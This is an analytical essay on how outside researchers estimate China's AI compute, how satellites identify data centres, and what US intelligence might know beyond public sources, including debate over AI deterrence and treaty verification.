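# Does public ignorance about Chinese AI compute mean that US intelligence is ignorant too?

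## What do outsiders know about Chinese AI compute, and how uncertain are they?

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialised for training and running AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful of these chips to China. The effect of that policy depends on how much compute Chinese companies and state bodies have anyway, from chips they bought before the rules tightened, made in China, smuggled in or rented abroad. No public inventory of this compute exists, so researchers outside government have estimated it, and their ranges are wide.

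Outside researchers produce open-source estimates, which use only public or purchasable material such as company filings, trade data, news reports and commercial satellite images. Governments can add classified collection, meaning information they gather secretly. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and covert access to computer networks. Human intelligence comes from people with access, including recruited agents and defectors. Government satellites supply images and other sensor readings, and allied services share some of what they collect (known as liaison). How much classified collection could add depends on what the outside researchers are missing.

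AI chips differ greatly in speed, so researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, defines it in its *Methodology* as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's, which is about 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A chip half as fast as the H100 counts as 0.5 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, which also affect how useful a chip is in practice.

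"Chinese compute" covers at least five separate unknowns:

- how many AI chips China has in total, in H100e;
- where the large data centres stand;
- who owns each site and who uses it, which are often different companies;
- what runs there, whether training, everyday use of finished models or military work;
- how much capacity Chinese firms rent abroad, usually called remote access.

Someone could know one of these well and another hardly at all. For example, a photograph can establish where a building is without showing who the tenant is.

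### Counting the chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed count by its analyst Aqib Zakaria. He added up the chips China could have acquired through any channel and those it could use remotely. He estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The last column below divides the top of each range by the bottom.

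| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

Estimates of remote access have the widest range, with a gap of 1.2 million H100e between the low and high ends. The gap for smuggling is nearly as wide, at 1.15 million, and relative to the amount of compute involved, the smuggling estimate is much less certain. The uncertainty depends on who has a reason to publish. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and report their sales. Chinese chip makers publish some shipment figures and will publish more as they go public, though converting their chips to H100e is less certain.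 Smugglers publish nothing, and cloud companies rarely name their customers.

Estimates of smuggled compute are also unstable. Zakaria ran a simulation that draws random values for each uncertain input, and its median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. News of a single case, an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised the median to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher cumulative total of 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

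The published range for the total is almost exactly the sum of the four channels' ranges, whose lower ends add up to about 1.75 million and upper ends to about 4.8 million. If the errors in the four channels were independent, they would be unlikely to all run low or high together, and a true 90% range would be narrower. But ChinaTalk says in the same article that it is confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude and would be shocked if it were accurate far beyond that. That warning is the better guide to the uncertainty, because each channel's range rests on judgements about what has gone unreported, and a simulation cannot correct those if they are wrong.

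Counting chips in H100e can also mislead because the unit is based on rated arithmetic speed. China bought roughly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 export rules, and these count as only about 224,000 H100e because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running finished models). For Chinese chips, the unit may overstate performance. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that rated speed may not reflect real-world performance.

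### The estimate from the demand side

The day after the supply-side count, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino published ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which starts from workloads instead of chips. He estimated that serving all of China's chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance takes about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users sit idle part of the time, so he divided by 55% to get about 431,000 installed. He added 128,000 for training, scaling up from the training run that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, for a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. Finally, he assumed that only 20% of the national fleet is in use at a given moment and divided by that to get 2.8 million.

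Two methods produced nearly the same number. Their listed inputs are mostly different, and the authors report that they compared figures only after finishing. The problem is the last step, which multiplies the answer by five by assuming 20% fleet utilisation. At 10% utilisation the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Almost any supply-side figure that people in the field found plausible would have fallen within that range.

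Corvino took the 20% from conversations and from the range others commonly propose. It is unclear how those people formed their view. If some of them compared visible workloads with known chip sales, their utilisation figure already depends on an estimate of the fleet, so using it to calculate the fleet's size partly returns what they assumed. Two colleagues at one newsletter probably also talk to many of the same people. Low utilisation has a little outside support. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, relays an estimate by the Chinese internet company Tencent that GPUs in Chinese computing centres average below 30%. That is consistent with Corvino's 20%, but equally consistent with 10% or 28%.

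Dividing by the 20% may also count idle time twice. ChinaTalk describes the 20% as the share of all chips China has ever purchased that are doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 that Corvino divides by it already includes idle chips, because he used the 55% to allow for idle time. Counting only chips at work gives about 237,000 for inference and, averaging his training hours over a year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. Reading the 20% more loosely, as the share of chips in regular service, avoids the double counting, but then the evidence for 20% would have to be about that share.

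The two totals also measure slightly different things. The supply-side total of 2.8 million H100e includes about a million of rented capacity abroad, and is 1.8 million without it. The demand-side total counts chips China has purchased. Their agreement therefore makes it less likely that either estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but it does little to narrow the range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the joint result as 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than either method supports.

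### China's share of the world total

Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of domestic production to calculate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). China's share of the number of chips is larger, about 18%, according to 何 (2026), who reported on the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The two shares differ because China relies on slower chips.

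ChinaTalk estimated that China had access to more than an eighth of a world total of 20 million H100e. Without rented compute, the share is about 9%, close to Epoch AI's 10%. But ChinaTalk took its figures for Huawei and for much of the legal Nvidia and AMD trade from Epoch, so the two estimates are not independent for those chips. Epoch also estimated that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies about 2 million in the country at the end of 2025. The published central estimates for chips physically in China therefore cluster around 1.8 to 2 million, partly because they share data.

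Older estimates of China's share are not comparable with these. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15% of the performance in a database of large AI systems, which covers less than all chips. Epoch's ownership data excluded smuggled chips until 30 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted computing clusters from Epoch's data, told readers to treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because coverage was limited and the infrastructure was opaque.

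### One campus in detail

Outsiders can know individual sites, such as Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, much better than the total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by August 2026 the campus held 81,000 H100e, with 170 MW of power available to the computing equipment. Satellite images show land clearing in October 2023, a first working building in June 2025, a second in May 2026 and a third that August. Epoch expects a fourth by the end of 2026, bringing the campus to 104,000 H100e. It puts the world's largest data centre by compute, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 1.11 million H100e.

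The 170 MW figure is more reliable than the 81,000 H100e figure. It comes from equipment visible outside the buildings, and Epoch AI reports that such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, that range would be about 120 to 240 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes two cross-checks, a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.

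Outsiders can't see which chips a building holds, so Epoch inferred about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B from what Huawei was selling when the buildings opened. This is a reasonable guess at a campus where Huawei owns the hardware, but elsewhere the same method could mislead badly. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so two buildings with the same cooling and electricity supply could differ by that factor in compute if one held smuggled Nvidia hardware.

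Horinger amounts to only about 4% of the 1.8 to 2 million H100e that researchers estimate China has. Epoch AI estimates that its site database covers 45% of AI compute worldwide, with a range of 30% to 78%, and most of the sites in it are American. Epoch warns that many centres below 100 MW may go unnoticed and could together be significant. China's National Data Administration has claimed that ten national clusters held more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to OKDiario's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial para robots*. If true, that considerably narrows down where the compute is, though each cluster is a region with dozens of projects and the claim comes from the government promoting the scheme.

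### Why official Chinese totals do not settle it

Chinese authorities publish compute totals in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second) or exaflops (a thousand petaflops). A chip's speed depends on the length, or precision, of the numbers it works with, because operations on longer numbers take more work. AI chips typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and far fewer on 32-bit ones. If a total doesn't state its precision, converting it to H100e can therefore give a figure that is off by a factor of two or much more.

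Public figures for computing capacity at Horinger conflict. Official documents put the whole development area, which has 62 data centre projects at various stages, at about 150,000 petaflops of installed capacity, of which 146,000 is "intelligent" computing used mainly for AI, ABC Color reports. Yet Epoch AI puts Huawei's campus, which is only part of that area, at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 160,000 petaflops. The officials may have counted 16-bit operations, in which case the comparable figure for the campus would be roughly 80,000 petaflops, well within the area's total. The official count may also predate the newest building, which opened in August 2026, or Epoch's estimate may be too high.

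The official national total also doesn't specify numerical precision. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's supply-side article cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. At 8 bits, that would be about 800,000 H100e, less than half of what researchers estimate is in the country. At 16 bits, it would be about 1.6 million, close to the outside estimates. But choosing 16 bits because it makes the figures agree would mean the official total is no longer an independent check on those estimates.

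*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) notes that the government's earlier plan for 2025 called for 300 exaflops, measured at a third precision, 32 bits. The 1,590 exaflops in the speech is about five times that target, but the two figures may differ in precision or in the machines they cover, so China may not have overshot its target by that much. It is also unclear whether Chinese officials count smuggled chips, which their owners may prefer not to declare.

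### Users, workloads and rented capacity

Much of the published data covers who owns AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use, and most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on. Even people who visit a data center may not learn who uses it. In September 2026, analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis visited the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and saw one of its halls operating. The energy company Envision is building the campus, which has a planned IT capacity of 800 MW, for two internet companies. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* does not name them.

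It is even harder for outsiders to tell what runs on the machines. Companies disclose some training runs, but outsiders argue over whether to believe them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, for instance, discusses whether the delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Finished models may contain traces of the hardware used. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, which must have rented or smuggled the chips. There is much less evidence about state use. The demand-side estimate assigns 45,000 H100e to government surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial systems combined. Corvino had less confidence in this number than in any other,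 and wrote that military AI leaves essentially no public trace.

Estimates of rented capacity vary the most. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e, and favours the low end if press reports are accurate. The upper bound mostly reflects what nobody has ruled out. By November 2026 ChinaTalk had a new model, in which rented compute made up about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in April. The rented amount had hardly changed, at roughly 1.2 million H100e, so the estimated total must have grown, to about 6 million if both figures are right. It is hard to say how much of that increase comes from new chips and how much from the change in model, and ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative.

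Outsiders can locate the large foreign sites more easily than they can identify the tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the capacity that Epoch's database lists at foreign sites with likely Chinese tenants. DayOne, which operates the two largest, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk infers that this is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which is very likely right. For smaller tenants, there is often no such hint. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, none would say.

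## When does public ignorance tell us anything about an intelligence agency's ignorance?

The cloud providers that declined to answer ChinaTalk know, or could work out, how much compute they rent to Chinese companies. Whether a US intelligence agency also knows depends on why the public doesn't. If the only obstacle is that a company won't answer a newsletter's questions, an agency may have other ways to find out. But the agency may know as little as the public does if the chips sit in an unmarked building leased by a shell company.

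A cause of ignorance is shared if it hinders both public researchers and intelligence agencies, and separate if it hinders only the public. Most real obstacles fall in between, because an agency can sometimes get past them.

### Records that China withholds from foreigners

Researchers abroad used to learn a good deal about Chinese companies from commercial databases of shareholders, affiliates, investments and lawsuits. They began to lose access after data rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took effect in September 2022. Wind Information, the leading Chinese financial data provider, told customers at the end of that year that it would restrict some business and economic data for users abroad, according to IAPP's *Leading Chinese financial data provider restricts offshore access*.

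In April 2023 the restrictions reached academic work. CNKI, a portal estimated to hold more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China, cut off foreign users' access to dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the census, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). The same month Qichacha, a company database, began requiring a Chinese phone number for access, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). The restrictions also covered patents and procurement documents, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023).

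The closure was uneven. More than ten overseas users of Wind told Bloomberg that they could still open everything except its corporate registry (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). By October data brokers had seen a business opportunity in the restrictions (Axios, *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions*, 2023), although the authorities were also cracking down on foreign auditors and due diligence firms. All of this reporting is from 2023, so it is better evidence of how the restrictions began than of what a foreign researcher can open today.

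Research on chips helped provoke the crackdown. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown, ChatGPT Crime*, relay the Journal's finding that reports from Washington think tanks had alarmed senior Chinese officials. Their examples include work on how the Chinese military acquires semiconductors. The Journal mentioned the use of CNKI by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET confirmed in *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* that it was notified in March of changes to its own access.

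Restrictions on foreign access to Chinese company records mostly hinder the public, not intelligence agencies. The records still exist and people in China can read them, so an agency needs a Chinese phone number, a helper in the country or a way into the database, all of which are easy to get by the standards of espionage. But agencies do lose something. The China Project notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited Qichacha in reports on China's space capabilities and its corporate credit system. Florida International University's *Open Source Intelligence in Crisis* lists government agencies among the institutions that rely on stable access to such data. Neither source shows that a spy agency lost the ability to get these records, but an analyst who could once look up a company's owner in seconds probably now has to ask a colleague with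 other priorities to obtain the record secretly.

It is less clear how much these records matter for counting compute. They can help identify who owns a data centre or won a contract to equip it, and ChinaTalk used tender documents for some of its ranges on rented capacity. They would help much less with smuggled chips, which buyers have good reason to keep out of the records. The best-documented cause of public ignorance may therefore explain little of the uncertainty about China's total compute.

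### Obstacles that an agency may share

Few people have tried to count Chinese compute. One analyst produced ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate, and he wrote that further research would almost certainly narrow the ranges for individual projects, especially research into the paper trails of companies building data centres in Southeast Asia. An intelligence agency has far more staff than a newsletter, but they only help if someone assigns them to the question, so an agency that hasn't looked could know no more than the public.

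Ordinary-looking buildings are harder to identify. A few thousand chips can fit in a hall that looks from above like any other warehouse or office block, and a sharper photograph of the roof won't show what is inside. An agency can investigate the building in other ways, such as through its power supply, its network traffic or the people who work there. But it first has to suspect that building, out of a great many similar ones in China.

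Deliberate concealment hinders both public researchers and intelligence agencies, and it may hinder the agencies more than the comparison suggests, because owners are usually hiding from foreign intelligence services. Smugglers of Nvidia chips likewise use false paperwork and intermediaries mainly to deceive US investigators, who threaten them far more than think tanks do. But smuggling needs sellers, shippers, buyers and technicians, and any of them could talk or send a careless message.

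Private cloud contracts fit neither group neatly. The provider, often an American company, has the customer's name and billing records. But ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses this compute without some way to look into cloud providers' operations. In its view, that would take an act of Congress or a Commerce Department rule requiring providers to identify their customers, which the Biden administration floated in January 2024. If so, the same legal obstacle keeps both the government and the public from getting this information from providers. An agency might still learn about a contract from the Chinese customer's side. ChinaTalk doesn't claim to know whether any agency has done so, but expresses hope that the government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

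Perhaps the best reason to think that agencies share the public's uncertainty about the total is that nobody may have that number. Spies are good at obtaining information that somebody has written down, such as a company's inventory or a ministry's spreadsheet. If owners don't declare smuggled chips to Chinese officials, a stolen official count would omit them, and the agency would have to estimate how many there are much as ChinaTalk did, though probably with better data.

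### Calculating the chance

These judgements can go into a formula. Let "blind" mean unable to establish a fact precisely enough for the purpose at hand. Then:

P(agency blind | public blind) = Σ P(cause | public blind) × P(agency blind | cause)

We can estimate the chance that the agency is ignorant too by multiplying each cause's share of public ignorance by the chance that it also keeps the agency from knowing, then adding the products. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody outside government has measured any of them. We count covert purchases as concealment and consider private cloud contracts later.

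| Cause | Share of public ignorance | Chance the agency is blind too | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld records | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Little effort | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary-looking buildings | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Concealment | 10% | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.28 |

On these assumptions, the agency doesn't know 28% of the facts that the public doesn't know. Withheld records account for half of the public's ignorance but less than a fifth of the agency's. Ordinary-looking buildings and concealment together account for 30% of the public's ignorance and about two thirds of the agency's.

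The result depends heavily on the weights. If withheld records had 80% of the weight, little effort 10%, and the other two causes 5% each, it would fall to about 0.17. If withheld records and little effort had 10% each, and ordinary-looking buildings and concealment 40% each, it would rise to 0.55. Moving ten percentage points of weight from withheld records to concealment adds 0.06. But whatever the weights, the result stays between 0.1 and 0.7, the lowest and highest chances in the third column, so anyone claiming that an agency is almost certainly ignorant has to argue for higher chances in that column.

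The third column is also open to dispute. If agencies depend on open databases more than I've assumed—

if, say, the chance in the first row is 0.4 instead of 0.1—the result rises to 0.43. Private cloud contracts also push it up. Give them a third of the total weight and a 0.5 chance of defeating the agency, scale the other causes down to make room, and the result is about 0.35.

How much public ignorance tells us about an agency's ignorance depends on the fact in question. An agency can probably learn who owns a known campus, since that is largely a matter of records. The national total depends much more on smuggling and rented capacity. Suppose an agency knew legal purchases and Chinese chip production exactly, at ChinaTalk's central estimates, and knew no more than ChinaTalk about the rest. Adding up the ranges for each channel would still give it a total of about 2.2 to 4.5 million H100e,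 compared with the public range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If it instead knew only smuggling and rented capacity exactly, the range would shrink to about 2.4 to 3.1 million. So an agency could know a great deal that outsiders don't and still have a wide range for the total.

The formula treats each case of ignorance as having a single cause, but causes can overlap. A data centre can be in a dull building and have a tenant whose records are closed to foreigners. If either a registry entry or a close look at the site would identify the tenant, an agency that gets the registry entry doesn't need the close look, and its chance of being ignorant is closer to 0.1 than 0.6. If it needs both, the chance is at least 0.6. Anyone using the formula would have to list such combinations separately.

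When the public knows little about a field, its ignorance of a particular fact is weak evidence that an agency is ignorant of it too. An agency can read whatever the public can, so we can assume it knows every fact the public knows. If the public is blind to 90% of the interesting facts about Chinese compute, a result of 0.28 means that the agency is blind to about 25% of all such facts (0.9 × 0.28). Learning that the public doesn't know a particular fact then raises the chance that the agency doesn't know it only from 25% to 28%. If the public were blind to just 30% of such facts, the same discovery would raise that chance from about 8% to 28%.

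The assumption that agencies keep up with public sources can also be wrong. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the national security outlet The Cipher Brief took this as a sign that the intelligence community had not looked far enough to give a warning. The officials' surprise is only indirect evidence, since an agency may have written a warning that they never read.

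### The dispute over observability

The fullest public argument about what rival states can see of each other's AI work comes from the literature on deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under it, a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every field) sabotages the project, and the threat of sabotage deters both sides from trying to build it. The scheme assumes that each side can see the other's large projects in time to sabotage them.

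There is a good case for that assumption. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Spying on a rival's technology is also a normal part of an intelligence service's job. Hendrycks has also argued that the most dangerous step, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people, would probably take months and be discernible. An agency would then have a few very large targets and plenty of time to study them, which is much easier than finding every chip in a country.

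The critics mostly accept that large data centres are visible but doubt that seeing them is enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress because a new algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. He gives the example of a US agency that sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly infers that it is rushing to build superintelligence. He adds that a breakthrough could come faster than an agency can confirm it, and that work spread over many labs and sites would strain intelligence collection.

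Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are also more doubtful about the hardware. They suggest that developers could spread training across sites or hide data centres underground, and that outsiders may not be able to tell how dangerous a project's models are even when the project is in plain view. In Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman writes that aircraft filters caught radioactive particles from a Soviet bomb test, but that superintelligence would probably leave no comparable trace.

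Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That may be a fair defence of the policy, but it doesn't show that visibility is good. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to secure agreements on inspections and other ways to verify what rivals are doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, yet the proposal relies on that threat to obtain the means of detection.

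The critics are less pessimistic about compute than they first appear. MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, because states could monitor those in practice. Arnold wants agencies to track algorithms, talent and energy as well as chips, and doesn't suggest that chips are the hardest of these to follow. Much of the doubt in this literature is therefore about what an AI system can do, and doesn't automatically apply to estimates of how many chips a country has.

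The optimists' evidence doesn't apply well here either, since much of it is about how poorly American labs protect their secrets. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy think tank IAPS, argues that US security probably won't stop China from following technical work inside American projects. Arnold expects it to be harder for the United States to follow Chinese projects, because Chinese firms have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance, though he notes that US analysts can study the models Chinese firms release openly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that mutual sabotage would need security strong enough to keep AI from non-state groups but weak enough for governments to see in. It lists as open research questions whether security will meet both conditions and how states would monitor each other. None of these works has evidence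 from inside an intelligence agency.

### What a strike, a treaty and an export-control case require

Both sides of that dispute ask whether observation would be good enough to act on. That depends on the action, so an agency could know enough for one purpose but not for another.

A state planning to sabotage an AI project, by cyberattack or missile, needs detailed knowledge of a few sites and has little use for an estimate of the country's total compute. It must know where the project runs, what it is doing and how close it is to finishing, and be confident that the building doesn't merely run chatbots. Outsiders can already locate Huawei's campus at Horinger, but its location doesn't reveal which workloads run there, and the campus holds only a small part of China's compute. If a project can move to other sites, the attacker needs to know those too. MIRI doubts that any attack would reach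 enough of the hardware, and notes that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of its potential targets.

A treaty that limits AI development requires confidence that nothing important is missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones, which includes ruling out secret data centres and large scattered collections of chips. The activities to be verified use thousands of AI chips for several months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the public estimates. The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's total differ by 3 million H100e, enough for 300 clusters of 10,000 H100e each. Even if an agency cut that gap by nine tenths, it could not rule out 30 such clusters.

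Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification and describe its effectiveness as unclear. They give satellite images and open-source information only a supporting role. The other layers, such as monitoring devices attached to chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers, mostly depend on the inspected country's cooperation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a similar problem for nuclear inspectors, who depend partly on tips from intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

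To judge whether export controls work, officials need totals and trends, and a rough figure can be enough. It would be useful to know whether smugglers have brought in nearer 200,000 or 1.3 million H100e, even if nobody could say where the chips are. To prosecute a smuggler, the government must identify particular chips, a seller and a buyer, and prove that the seller knew the sale was illegal. It also needs evidence that it is willing to show in court, which may exclude an intercepted message if revealing it would expose the source. The government could therefore know one smuggling ring in detail and have little better idea than ChinaTalk of how many others there are.

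## What can government satellites and sensors add to commercial imagery?

Outsiders can match satellite photography more closely than any other kind of classified collection, because companies sell sharp images to anyone who pays. The government's advantage depends on what its satellites and sensors detect that commercial ones miss, and on how much more of China it can search.

### From an image to an estimate of compute

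Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from an announcement, a news report or another database before looking for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish a data hall from a warehouse. Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, but the cables coming out are still visible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, 50 cm pixels are enough to identify the main features of a large site. Identifying the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally requires pixels under 30 cm.

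A series of satellite images shows when builders clear the land and put up the halls. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide such images for free, with 10 m pixels. Satellite images can also expose a false claim. Khazna, which is building a large data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August, though the company may have meant something else by the term.

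The next step is to estimate power. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can use. Epoch counts the cooling units and measures their fans, then estimates each unit's capacity with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, and the site's permit implies about 212 MW.

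Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the model's estimate, because the same equipment can run at different operating points. The errors were smaller where Epoch had another figure to compare with, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips. In those cases, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figure. But Epoch tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so they test its accuracy less well than independent figures would.

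Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Analysts estimate compute by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, and multiplying by the chip's rated speed. They usually have to infer which chips are installed, as at Horinger, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. Epoch's estimate for Horinger implies about 480 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient and would give about 1,200. A 100 MW building could therefore hold 48,000 or 119,000 H100e, depending on the hardware.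 If the power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range is 34,000 to 167,000.

### How small a site can a satellite find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most sites above about 10 MW (enough power for roughly 10,000 H100e) if nobody is hiding them. Detection falls off sharply below that size because the cooling equipment looks increasingly ordinary.

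| Site | Power | Typical cooling | Where else similar equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much bigger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW site stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. It can fit in about 2,000 m². In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. These shares may differ in China.

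The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to distinguish data centres from other buildings. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we can't tell where in that range detection starts to fail. Four sites are also too few to show that small data centres are undetectable, since a program that could find 40% of them would still miss all four about 13% of the time.

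Finding every large site in a sample is also easier than searching a country, where analysts must rule out false alarms too. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of a million industrial buildings, they would have 10,000 false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show detection is possible at 10 MW but can't establish the smallest detectable site. They add that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that don't appear in public research.

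The limit is on power, so how much compute can escape notice depends on the chips. At Horinger's ratio, a 10 MW site holds only about 4,800 H100e of Huawei hardware, but it would hold about 12,000 H100e of Nvidia's newest chips. The newest smuggled chips are therefore the easiest to house in an inconspicuous building.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The whole Horinger campus today is smaller than 100,000 H100e. They also try to set an upper limit on their estimate of a hidden cluster's size by counting chips that nobody has traced to an owner, but there are on the order of a million of these worldwide, so the limit is too high to reveal much about China.

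An ordinary factory may be the easiest place to hide a data center. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out that equipment can reach an industrial building in normal shipments and that staff can come and go without attracting attention. They consider a mine or excavated cavity harder to use, and the seabed much harder, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

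The power supply is harder to disguise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) note that even public images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as a large data centre. But the lines don't prove that a smelter still makes aluminium, and Scher and colleagues suggest that treaty inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check.

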